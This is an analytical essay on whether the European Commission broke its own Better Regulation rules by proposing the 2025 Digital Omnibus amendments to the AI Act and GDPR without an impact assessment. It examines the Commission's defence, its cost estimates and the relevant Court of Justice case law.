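# The complaint that the EU's Digital Omnibus was proposed without an impact assessment

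## The proposals and the EU's rules on impact assessments

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two regulations, together known as the Digital Omnibus, that would amend the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several other digital laws. It published no impact assessment with either proposal. Critics complain that this omission broke the Commission's own rules on law-making.

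An impact assessment is a report in which the Commission defines a problem, compares policy options and estimates their economic, social, environmental and fundamental-rights effects before proposing a law. In principle, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then amend and adopt it. By the time they see a proposal, the Commission has already rejected the alternatives. Lawmakers and the public can use the impact assessment to find out what those alternatives were and why the Commission rejected them.

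### What the two proposals would change

An omnibus is a law that amends several existing laws at once. The Commission's current series began in February 2025 with Omnibus I, which cut companies' duties on sustainability reporting and due diligence. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the digital package to the Commission's work programme for 2025. Six days before the proposals came out, ECNL's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025) announced a protest by over 120 civil society groups and trade unions. Niestadt also describes a second step, a "fitness check" of the cumulative effect of the EU's digital rules. The Commission proposed its amendments before carrying out this review, on which it was still collecting views in March 2026.

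The AI proposal, COM(2025) 836, amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, whose heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Niestadt lists its main changes, among them:

- The high-risk duties, due to start on 2 August 2026, would start only once technical standards or similar compliance tools were ready. The latest dates would be 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
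- Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI ("AI literacy"). The Commission and the member states would promote it instead.
- Providers who conclude that a system is not high-risk, because it does only a narrow or procedural task, would no longer have to register it in an EU database.
- Companies could, exceptionally and under safeguards, process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

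The data proposal, COM(2025) 837, covers more laws. Its main elements, as set out in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, are these:

- Pseudonymised data (data with the names replaced by codes, for instance) would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no means of re-identifying the people concerned.
- Companies could rely on their "legitimate interest", a legal basis in the GDPR that does not depend on consent, to train and run AI systems on personal data, subject to conditions.
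- Cookie rules would move from the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidential communications, into the GDPR, with more exemptions from consent and a way for users to set their choice once in the browser.
- The Data Act, which governs access to data and switching between cloud services, would absorb three other data laws.
- Organisations would report cybersecurity and data incidents through a single EU entry point.

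### Where each proposal stands

The AI proposal is now law. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

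Lawmakers changed the text before adopting it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its staff updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the start dates for the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed those dates only as outer limits. Philip Haynes, in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, describes a softened literacy duty, under which companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. He also describes new bans on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, neither of which is in Niestadt's list of the Commission's main proposed changes. An impact assessment can no longer inform the vote on this half of the Digital Omnibus.

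By contrast, lawmakers have not finished with the data proposal. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They dropped some of the Commission's more contested ideas. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) reports that they kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and preferred national entry points for incident reports to a single European one. They also rejected the plan for browser-level cookie choices, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Anonymous government sources told Rudl that Germany had wanted, among other things, a prior impact assessment of the change to the cookie rules. If they are right, at least one national government objected to the lack of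 an assessment, though only for the cookie rules.

Parliament must now settle its position, which Rudl expected it to do in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that, so an assessment of the data proposal could still reach lawmakers before they decide. The privacy organisation noyb analysed over 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts alone for its *Ranking* of members of Parliament. On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposals came out, a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies appealed to lawmakers over the data proposal. The French human rights league (LDH) published their statement as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

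### How the Commission prepares a law

Three texts governed the Commission's preparatory work in November 2025. The Commission's own Better Regulation Guidelines, a 2021 staff working document (SWD(2021) 305), contain the main requirements, and its Better Regulation Toolbox, in the July 2023 version, contains the detail. The third is the Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, which Parliament, the Council and the Commission concluded in 2016.

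The Guidelines and the Toolbox are internal rules, but the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, gives them more weight than office procedure. Her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) treats them as the way the Commission carries out its treaty duties of openness and broad consultation, and cites case law under which an institution that publishes internal rules limits its own discretion.

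In the full procedure, the Commission starts with a call for evidence, which is meant to gather information early. It publishes a short description of the problem and its initial ideas, and anyone may respond, normally within four weeks. The Ombudsman points out that outsiders know little at this stage about the options the Commission is considering, so they cannot say much about them. For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission ran one call covering both proposals, from 16 September to 14 October 2025, and published the proposals 36 days after the call closed.

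The Commission then holds a public consultation, usually a questionnaire that stays open for twelve weeks. It can use the consultation to test its view of the problem and the possible remedies on the people those remedies would affect. It may also consult particular groups directly, such as small firms or national regulators.

The department in charge then writes the impact assessment, drawing on those replies and its own research. Under the Guidelines, the report must answer seven questions: what the problem is, why the EU should act, what the action should achieve, what options exist, what effects each would have and on whom, how the options compare, and how the Commission will later check whether the law worked. One option is always the baseline, which is what would happen if the EU did nothing new. Under the Interinstitutional Agreement, the analysis should also use figures as well as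 description where possible, respect fundamental rights, and consider competitiveness and paperwork, particularly for small businesses.

On incident reporting, for example, the Commission proposed one European entry point, while the Council prefers national ones. An impact assessment would have compared both designs with the existing arrangements, estimated the costs of each to companies and authorities, considered the effects on security, and given reasons for the preferred design. The Council could still have disagreed, but it would have had the Commission's comparison available.

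A draft impact assessment goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body of Commission officials and outside experts that checks the quality of the evidence and reasoning. The Board does not judge whether the policy is a good idea. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise the draft and resubmit it. After a second negative opinion, the proposal can go forward only by a decision at political level. Because the Board reviews the draft assessment, a proposal without one ordinarily skips this check too.

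The last internal step is the inter-service consultation, in which the lead department circulates the draft law to the Commission's other departments. A data protection lawyer in one of them may notice a problem that its drafters missed. The Ombudsman describes the aim as a holistic and balanced view. Under the Commission's fast-track procedure, the consultation lasts 48 hours. The Commissioners then adopt the proposal together and send it to Parliament and the Council. They attach an explanatory memorandum, which gives the reasons for the proposal, and any impact assessment with the Board's opinion.

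### When the rules require an assessment

The Guidelines require the Commission to carry out an impact assessment when two conditions are met. The initiative must be likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects or to involve significant spending, and the Commission must have a real choice about what to propose. Niestadt quotes the Toolbox's wording for the second condition, "a choice between alternative policy options".

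The Interinstitutional Agreement contains a similar commitment for initiatives with significant expected effects. It also says that initiatives in the Commission's annual work programme should, "as a general rule", come with an impact assessment. The Digital Omnibus was in the 2025 programme, so an assessment was the default and the Commission has to explain why there was none. The rule allows exceptions, but the Agreement does not list them. The Commission can also cite the Agreement's provisions that impact assessments must not cause undue delay and are no substitute for political decisions. For changes that lawmakers make themselves, such as the new bans in the AI law, Parliament and the Council undertook to assess substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary.

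### Two ways of going without one

The Commission can omit an impact assessment on either of two grounds, and they rest on quite different claims.

The first ground is that one of the two conditions in the Guidelines is not met. Either the Commission has no real choice, because it is only putting into law something already decided elsewhere, or it has a choice but expects no significant effects, as with a correction or a technical update. In both cases, the Commission is claiming that the content of the proposal gives an assessment nothing useful to compare or measure. It needs no derogation, since the requirement never applied. An outsider can test the claim by reading the proposal and asking whether it could have been done differently and whether people or companies would notice the difference.

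The second ground is urgency. The Commission accepts that the proposal would ordinarily need an impact assessment but claims that there is no time to prepare one. It then needs a derogation, a decision to excuse the proposal from the requirement. The Commission must still produce an analytical document, which sets out the evidence behind the proposal, within three months of adopting the proposal. For proposals adopted on 19 November 2025, the deadline would have been 19 February 2026.

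The Ombudsman found that the rules on this second route did not define urgency or describe what an analytical document should contain. In 2026 the Commission listed minimum contents for these documents, but it agreed only to reflect on defining urgency. The Ombudsman also doubts that the three-month deadline is short enough when lawmakers finish within a few months, since the document is supposed to inform the debate before they vote. The AI proposal took a little over eight months from publication to entry into force, and both Parliament and the Council had their negotiating positions by 26 March 2026, five weeks after a three-month deadline would have expired.

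If the Commission argues that no assessment was needed, that argument fails if the proposal turns out to have large effects and obvious alternatives. The Commission then cannot defend the omission by citing the need for speed unless it also obtained a derogation. If it relies on urgency from the start, large effects do not undermine its case, because the derogation exists for proposals that have them. Critics can instead dispute whether the matter could wait, who granted the derogation and why, and whether the analytical document arrived in time to be useful. The Commission relied on the first ground for the AI proposal, calling the amendments "technical in nature", whereas it had pleaded urgency for the sustainability omnibus.

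## Whether the Digital Omnibus needed an impact assessment

The critics' complaint amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. The Commission must assess a proposal if it is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a real choice about what to propose.
2. The Digital Omnibus is likely to have significant effects.
3. The Commission had a real choice about what to put in it.
4. No exemption applied.

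If all four hold, the Commission broke its own rules.

Hardly anyone disputes the rule itself, which member states restate in the Council of the EU's annual report, *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026). The Commission made 116 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure in 2025, and the report lists 78 that came without an assessment, including both halves of the Digital Omnibus. Such omissions are common, so the lack of an assessment doesn't by itself prove that the Commission broke the rule.

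Niestadt reports that Parliament, in a resolution of 11 September 2025, urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all legislative proposals. This was a political demand that left the existing exemptions in place, so the Commission broke no rule merely by disregarding it. The Commission cited the resolution in the data proposal as support for simplification, but did not mention the call for assessments.

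Critics mostly argue that the effects are significant. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the package "a massive reopening of EU's core digital protections" in *Commission’s Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025). According to Niestadt, the consumer organisation BEUC argues that the proposals go far beyond "targeted modification". In *AI* (2026), noyb tied this point to procedure, arguing that the Commission had promised only minor changes, chosen a fast track for that reason, and carried out no fundamental rights assessment. EDRi also complained of "legislative shortcuts that circumvented democratic scrutiny", although its press release does not mention impact assessments.

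The Jacques Delors Centre makes the fullest version of the argument in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). It argues that both proposals make substantive changes and that the Commission should have assessed them first. One stated aim of the data proposal is to unlock "opportunities in the use of data", and the think tank says the Commission could have compared how different ways of doing that would affect fundamental rights. For the AI proposal, it says the Commission could have examined the risks to people while the high-risk rules were on hold.

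The think tank adds that a comparison with the status quo was possible "at the very least". That is true of every proposal, so if doing nothing counted as a real choice, the condition would never exempt any of them. To show that the Commission had a real choice, the critics need to identify alternatives that someone might have preferred.

### The Commission's answer

The European Commission called the amendments "technical in nature" in its explanatory memorandum to the AI proposal. It wrote that they would make rules "already agreed at political level" more efficient to implement, and that they left no policy options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

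The European Commission gave almost the same reasons for not carrying out a full impact assessment of the data proposal. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it described the amendments as "targeted and technical in their nature" and "not prone to multiple policy options", and said that going without a full assessment was in line with the Better Regulation Guidelines. It dropped the words about political agreement, which is understandable because the proposal would rewrite the GDPR's central definition, that of personal data.

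The Commission is therefore arguing that the requirement never applied. It doesn't plead urgency or mention a derogation in either passage. The law firm Arendt notes in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* that the last recital of the AI proposal asks for entry into force "as a matter of urgency", but that concerns how soon the law should take effect. The Council of the EU also records that the Commission considers omnibus and simplification proposals in general politically urgent, and that it gives this as the reason for publishing so many staff working documents in place of assessments. For these two proposals, the reason on record is that there was nothing to compare.

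The Commission's own forecasts weaken any argument that the effects were too small to require an impact assessment. It expected a "significant reduction in administrative burden" from the AI proposal and savings of at least €1 billion a year from the data proposal. The Guidelines refer to significant economic effects, which include savings as well as costs. In the data memorandum, the Commission also wrote that it expected "very targeted amendments" to have "a high impact in providing legal certainty". It can hardly claim both large benefits and negligible effects, so its defence has to rest on the lack of a real choice.

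Some national governments had doubts about this kind of defence across the whole omnibus series, according to the Council's annual report, which summarises their discussions of packages I to X. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* identifies the data proposal as number VII in the series. Some delegations could understand the lack of an assessment for elements strictly limited to simplification, though they did not like it. They also observed that omnibuses usually contain elements that go further, and they asked the Commission for better analysis of those. On that view, the defence may hold for only some of the amendments.

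### Five changes

Conformity assessment bodies check whether certain products meet legal requirements before companies may sell them. A body that checks medical devices needs an official designation for that work and would need another under the AI Act. The Commission proposed letting it file one application and go through one assessment for both. Slides in the Council of the EU's register give two reasons for the change. The two procedures duplicated each other, and there was a risk of having too few designated bodies when the rules began to apply. Bodies would still have to qualify and products would still have to pass their checks. There may be other ways to merge the paperwork, but an impact assessment comparing them would have told lawmakers very little.

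The Commission proposed moving the AI literacy duty, which requires companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, from companies to governments. It had some reason to dislike the existing duty, which it called "unspecified", and it kept the separate training duties for companies that use high-risk systems. But the move changes who must act and who pays, and by the Commission's own estimates it accounts for about half of the savings from the AI proposal. The Jacques Delors Centre doubts that governments could offer meaningful training without new costs of their own.

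It was also easy to find at least three workable policies: keep the duty, soften it or shift it to governments. Niestadt reports that small firms answering the Commission's call for evidence had asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. Two data protection bodies wanted companies to keep the duty: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own handling of data. Lawmakers settled on a softened duty.

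Under the Commission's design, the rules for high-risk AI would have started six months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and no later than December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they would have started twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than August 2028. Niestadt describes what others wanted instead. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, proposed making these two deadlines fixed start dates. The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. NGOs and citizens disputed that the timetable needed revising at all.

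An impact assessment would normally have compared these designs. A date that depends on standards protects companies from having to comply before they know how, but they cannot plan around it, and EDRi complained of a delay "without a clear timeline". A fixed date lets companies plan, but if the standards are late again, they will have to comply before they know how. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, the same ones that CCIA Europe had proposed.

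Whether the effects were significant is more debatable. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, a critic of the package, conceded that the postponement would only delay the AI Act's obligations and not radically change them (Leufer (2025), in *Digital Rights Are on the Chopping Block in the European Commission’s Omnibus*). The law firm Steptoe also thought that the amendments would not substantially alter the overall obligations, but it called the postponement the most significant change (Steptoe's *The European Commission Published Its Proposed Reform of the EU Data Protection*). For uses such as recruitment, the delay runs to 16 months. Although it is temporary, it could have lasting effects on someone whom a badly tested system rejects for a job in the meantime.

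The Commission's answer is weakest on the definition of personal data. Under its proposed text, the GDPR would in principle not apply to an organisation's handling of data if the organisation has no means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the people in that data.

The Commission's defence is that it was codifying rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. This would be a reasonable argument if the text matched the rulings, because a legislator who only writes down what a court has decided has few choices to make. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, was still making a version of it in November 2026, when he told a privacy conference that the GDPR amendments drew on the Court's case law and the EDPB's opinions (Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). But the EDPB and the EDPS described the new definition as "going far beyond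 a technical amendment" and beyond the case law too, in passages that the Jacques Delors Centre quotes. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) also found the reading of the case law questionable and warned that it could reduce the practical reach of the GDPR.

The member states then decided instead to keep the existing definition and, as White reports, added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. Supporters of reform objected. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was giving more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. A Swedish business confederation called the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). Both sides evidently think it matters which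 text becomes law, and that is hard to reconcile with the view that the amendment was technical and had no alternatives.

Whether the new article on legitimate interest for AI training needed an impact assessment is a closer question, because the Commission could fairly say that it was tidying up existing practice. Providers already often rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, but lawyers dispute whether they may. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the article would settle the dispute in the providers' favour. The Council kept the idea.

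noyb describes the same article, in the Council's version, as a "digital expropriation". It argues that companies could use data people entered decades ago, including data about people who were never their customers, and that the safeguards mentioned in the text would apply anyway. This is an advocate's reading. Legitimate interest under the GDPR normally requires a company to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, and noyb's claim is that the new article would decide that balance in advance. If noyb is right, the effects are enormous. If the article only confirms what companies may already do, they are much smaller. An impact assessment could have narrowed the gap between these two accounts.

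The Commission had a choice about how to handle the disputed legal question, even if the Council's agreement suggests that the Commission's option has broad support among governments. It could have left the question to the courts, required consent for some kinds of data, or given people an unconditional right to opt out.

Some of the disagreement was already on record when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. In the call for evidence that closed that October, business representatives had asked for later dates for the high-risk rules, and NGOs had opposed them. The Commission acknowledged in the AI memorandum that opinions had differed on some of the more tailored measures. This matters because lawmakers amend most proposals, so their changes to these ones do not show that the Commission saw a choice at the time.

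The omnibus format also weakens the Commission's case. The Guidelines apply their two conditions to an initiative as a whole, so a proposal with dozens of harmless amendments can still need an assessment because of a single important one that isn't technical. In the data proposal, the change to the definition of personal data is probably enough to require one. The case is less clear for the AI proposal, because most of its contents are procedural and its largest change is a postponement. But the Commission had real alternatives on both the timetable and the literacy duty, and it expected substantial savings from its changes to each.

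### The case for speed

The Commission could have made a better case for skipping an impact assessment than the one in its memoranda, at least for the AI proposal. Lawmakers had agreed the AI Act only in 2024, after an impact assessment and long negotiations, and the Commission said it wanted to help that law work rather than reopen its aims. It had learned from consultations that member states were late in designating authorities and that the technical standards were not ready. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so without a change in the law, companies would have had to meet them before the standards were finished.

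Even without an assessment, the law entered into force only six days before the deadline. If the Commission had first held a twelve-week public consultation and then written an assessment, lawmakers would have had to work much faster to meet it.

The Commission was also doing what EU leaders had asked. At the European Council on 23 October 2025, they called on it to "swiftly bring forward" more simplification packages, including on digital rules. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus as an immediate first step and left the deeper analysis to the Digital Fitness Check. The Jacques Delors Centre says the Commission plans to adopt the Fitness Check in the first quarter of 2027.

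Industry groups generally wanted the same thing. Connect Europe and GSMA called for swift adoption of the AI proposal, and CCIA Europe considered the delay to the high-risk rules necessary. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, called it "a step forward" but warned that simplification alone would not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. An impact assessment would have left companies preparing for August 2026 unsure for months longer which rules to prepare for.

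Critics have replies to most of these arguments. Leufer answers the argument that politicians had already agreed the rules with an example from the AI Act. Leufer says the exemption for systems that their own providers judge not to be high-risk survived the original negotiations only because lawmakers required providers to register its use publicly. The Commission proposed to drop that requirement. Leufer considers this the worst of the AI Act amendments because authorities would no longer know who had exempted themselves. Even the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that broadly supported the AI proposal, wanted providers to register or notify such decisions where necessary. If registration was a condition of the exemption, removing it reopens a political agreement.

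The August deadline explains the haste over the high-risk dates but little else. The Commission did not have to change the literacy duty or the registration rules by the same day. It could have proposed the postponement separately and taken longer over the rest. It had split its sustainability omnibus this way in February 2025, with the new dates in one directive and the substantive changes in another, although it assessed neither.

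EU leaders also put limits on their request for speed. In June 2025 they wanted simpler laws "without undermining predictability, policy goals, and high standards". In December, a few weeks after the proposals came out, national ministers called on the Commission to carry out thorough assessments consistently wherever it expected significant effects.

The Digital Fitness Check is a poor substitute for an impact assessment. It studies the cumulative effect of existing rules, which may well produce useful evidence, but it will not compare alternatives to amendments that are already law, as those to the AI Act now are. The Commission also proposed changes to some laws long before it planned to evaluate them. It expected to evaluate the Data Act in 2028 and the AI Act in 2029, and most of the Data Act had applied for only ten weeks when the Commission proposed to amend it.

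More fundamentally, the Commission claimed that its amendments were technical and had no alternatives, and a shortage of time cannot make either claim true. The case for speed is also weak in itself for the data proposal, because the GDPR faced no deadline comparable to August 2026. Duball reports that a year after the Commission published that proposal, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, expected Parliament's internal talks alone to run past February 2027.

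## What the Commission published instead, and whether it is enough in law

Instead of an impact assessment, the European Commission gave lawmakers one supporting paper for both proposals, the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). It is about 150 pages long. The Commission published it on the same day as the proposals, which avoids the Ombudsman's objection to analytical documents that arrive too late. The Commission describes the existing rules on data, incident reporting, AI and online platforms, reports complaints about them, presents its remedies and estimates savings. The annexes summarise the consultations, check the effects on competitiveness and on small firms, and list the reporting duties in EU digital law.

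The Commission expects businesses to save at least €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and public authorities another €1 billion. The business figure is roughly three years of recurring savings, at €1.34 billion a year, plus €1.04 billion in one-off savings. For this figure, the Commission assumes that the whole Digital Omnibus enters into force by early 2027. The AI proposal met that date, but the data proposal, which accounts for most of the savings, will almost certainly miss it because Parliament may not have a negotiating position before February 2027.

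### The consultations

In spring 2025 the Commission ran three public consultations, on its AI strategy, its data strategy and the revision of the Cybersecurity Act. All three included questions about simplification, and together they drew 718 responses. The call for evidence that autumn drew 513, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* for the AI proposal (512 in the staff working document). A panel of small firms added 106. The Commission also held three high-level meetings on how existing rules were working, five focus groups and many bilateral meetings.

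Niestadt calls the consultations "quite brief", although the Commission consulted often that year. The three spring consultations were about other initiatives, and none lasted the usual twelve weeks. Only the four-week call for evidence covered the Digital Omnibus as a whole.

Companies and business associations sent 63% of the replies to that call, NGOs 9.4% and consumer organisations 1.6%. Businesses know what compliance costs them, so their answers are good evidence of those costs but weaker evidence of what people would lose if the rules changed.

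By the Commission's own account, all stakeholders, including businesses, warned against a broad reopening of the GDPR, and most member states wanted only targeted changes. Stakeholders did ask for a clearer definition of personal data. But the Court of Justice ruling that the Commission cites on this point came on 4 September 2025, seven weeks after the Commission's main meeting with stakeholders on the GDPR and twelve days before the call for evidence opened.

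### Compared with a full assessment

| Element | In a full impact assessment | In the staff working document |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What would happen without new EU action | A description of current rules and problems, with some costs of leaving them alone, such as €1.64 billion a year for cookie banners |
| Options | Several, compared with one another | One remedy per problem in the GDPR and AI chapters, apart from a brief comparison of postponing the high-risk AI rules with keeping the date |
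| Effects on companies | Costs and savings | Savings where the Commission could calculate them, and a general expectation that the costs of adapting will be limited |
| Effects on individuals | Who gains, who loses and by how much | An estimate of time lost to cookie banners, but no figures for individuals in the GDPR and AI chapters |
| Fundamental rights | Effects of each option | About a page on the AI changes and a few paragraphs on the GDPR changes |
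| Outside check | An opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board | None mentioned in the AI memorandum, where the Commission says it relied mainly on internal analysis |

The Jacques Delors Centre complains that the Commission considered no other options and no potential negative impacts. This is nearly right about the options but overstated about the impacts. The Commission concedes, for example, that the market for data intermediaries (firms that broker data sharing) could become less transparent if they no longer had to register. It also accepts that narrowing public bodies' access to company data could, in theory, reduce the social value of the Data Act. It judges the transparency risk to be limited and weighs the lost social value against the high cost to businesses, but it does not quantify the loss of transparency or social value.

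The think tank has a stronger case when it says that the Commission calculated savings and called the result a cost-benefit analysis. The Commission's own Toolbox stresses that officials should compare savings with indirect costs and lost benefits. Companies that had already prepared for the August 2026 deadline, for instance, might have to pay to adapt again.

A reviewer might also have caught slips such as the one in the Commission's calculation for cookie banners. The Commission estimates that people in the EU spend 334 million hours a year on the banners, worth about €11.2 billion at average hourly labour costs. Because most of this is free time, it values an hour at 30% to 70% of the wage and arrives at €3.36 billion to €5.6 billion. But 70% of €11.2 billion is €7.84 billion, and the Commission's upper figure corresponds to 50%.

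### The GDPR chapter

The Commission devotes a single paragraph to the change to the definition of personal data. It writes that the new text reflects recent case law, would give companies more certainty and would probably encourage them to pseudonymise more data. It does not estimate how much data would fall outside the GDPR or discuss what that would mean for the people concerned.

Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the records to a company that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. Under the Commission's text, the GDPR would in principle not apply to the company's use of those records, so a patient could not rely on it to demand a copy or object to that use. This may be acceptable if re-identification is very rare, and the Commission could have used an impact assessment to find out how rare it is.

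The chapters on data sharing, cookies, incident reporting and AI each have a section on preserving the objectives of the rules. The GDPR chapter has none, but the Commission covers the subject at the end, under "Estimated impacts". It asserts that the amendments "would not negatively impact individuals' fundamental rights" and could even improve data protection, because companies would understand their duties better and concentrate on riskier uses of data. It then gives detailed reasons for only two changes: a narrower duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data, and a wider power to refuse abusive requests for access to it.

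It doesn't give similar reasons for the definition of personal data or for the article on AI training. Earlier in the chapter, it does describe safeguards for sensitive data that ends up in a training set by accident. Developers would have to try to keep such data out, remove it when they found it and prevent it from appearing in a system's output.

Even the reasoning on access requests is open to dispute. The European Commission argues that people could still use the right of access to protect their data and that companies would have to prove abuse, but it also wants to lower the burden of proof for excessive requests. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for Parliament's internal market committee (IMCO), reports the wider concern that people also use access requests to hold organisations to account, including in employment and research, and that companies would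 have to guess at their motives. Researchers cited by the Jacques Delors Centre say the change would also conflict with case law that does not tie the right to any particular purpose.

The Commission says it cannot quantify the savings from the GDPR amendments precisely. Most of the figures it does give are about the benefits of the existing law. It cites a Cisco survey in which 96% of respondents thought the benefits of spending on privacy outweighed the costs, and an estimate by the French data protection authority that the GDPR has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in cybersecurity losses. Neither figure shows that the amendments would do harm. But if the current rules produce benefits on this scale, the Commission should have considered whether its changes would reduce them.

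### Where the AI savings come from

The Commission's estimates for the AI proposal are easier to check, because it published the arithmetic. It expects total savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. A single amendment, which ends companies' duty to ensure AI literacy, accounts for €222.75 million of this, or between half and three quarters of the total.

To get this figure, the Commission started with the 1.65 million EU companies that have ten or more employees. Eurostat data suggest that 13.5% of them, or 222,750, use AI. The Commission then assumed that each would save €1,000 a year.

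The €1,000 average is a judgement by the Commission. The Commission surveyed members of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the AI Act, and received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question on literacy costs, 36% expected to pay up to €10,000 a year and over a quarter expected to pay more. It chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented and because many companies would train their staff anyway. Both reasons are sensible, but they could equally justify €500 or €2,000, which would make the total about €111 million or €446 million.

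The calculation leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, whose inclusion would increase the savings. It also leaves out what governments would spend on promoting literacy and any harm from less training, such as a recruiter relying on a score alone despite a warning in the system's instructions.

The AI Act's original impact assessment cannot fill this gap. The European Commission says the staff working document builds on that assessment "in many cases", but the assessment did not cover the literacy duty, which Parliament and the Council added during negotiations on the Act. The largest saving in the Commission's estimate comes from moving that duty to governments, but lawmakers have softened the duty instead.

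Most of the remaining savings, €68 million to €204 million a year, come from postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission took its earlier estimate of compliance and verification costs, €200 million to €600 million a year, and calculated that missing standards would add 34%. This percentage comes from the same survey, in which a fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% a rise of 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. If the top group is counted at 80% and the other two at their midpoints, the average is 34% only when those who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57%, so the Commission may have underestimated the yearly saving. But it also lists the saving as recurring, although a postponement can save money only until the rules start to apply.

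The smallest saving comes from ending registration for systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The Commission expects this to save 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year across the EU. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that the public would know less about these systems and that authorities may have to spend more on enforcement. Even a modest increase in enforcement costs could cancel out the savings.

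When the Commission estimated what national authorities would save by handing some supervision to its AI Office, it subtracted the extra staff the office would need. The think tank's claim that the Commission also considered no costs for any amendment is therefore not quite true.

In the staff working document, the European Commission also accepts that starting the high-risk rules later could delay their benefits for people's rights. It concludes that the delay is proportionate because, without standards, the rules might be unworkable or extremely expensive. In the memorandum, it says only that it expects the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same. The staff working document is better reasoned, but it doesn't estimate how many job applicants or borrowers would have to wait for protection.

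Parliament's committee tried to fill some of the gaps by commissioning a study from outside researchers. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė finished it in February 2026, three months after the Commission published its analysis and in time for Parliament's work on both proposals. They separate amendments that remove duplication from those that change how safeguards work, and find the GDPR changes the most far-reaching. But they relied on desk research, interviews and the texts of the proposals, which are better suited to mapping disagreements than to measuring effects. They first recommend that Parliament require a clearer justification and evidence base for each major amendment, including who would gain or lose, which is much of what an impact assessment would contain.

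### What the Court of Justice requires

A law can be valid even if the Commission broke its own rules when preparing it. The closest precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019). The EU had tightened its firearms directive in 2017, after terrorist attacks, based on a proposal that had no impact assessment. The Czech Republic asked the Court to annul the directive, arguing that lawmakers had too little information to judge whether the new rules were proportionate, meaning suited to their aim and no stricter than necessary. Hungary added that the Interinstitutional Agreement calls for an assessment of initiatives in the Commission's work programme.

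The Court dismissed the case. It held that an assessment must be carried out "as a rule" if a proposal is likely to have significant effects, but that the Agreement does not always require one. Omitting an assessment does not breach the principle of proportionality if lawmakers are in "a particular situation requiring it to be dispensed with" and have enough information to judge proportionality by other means.

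The Court did not explain what made the situation particular. It turned directly to the information available to the institutions, which included an evaluation of the old directive, nine studies, consultations with experts and member states' own assessments of the measures. The Czech Republic objected that none of the studies concerned the effects of the new measures. The Court was satisfied because the material covered the security problems in dispute and contained specific recommendations for changing the rules.

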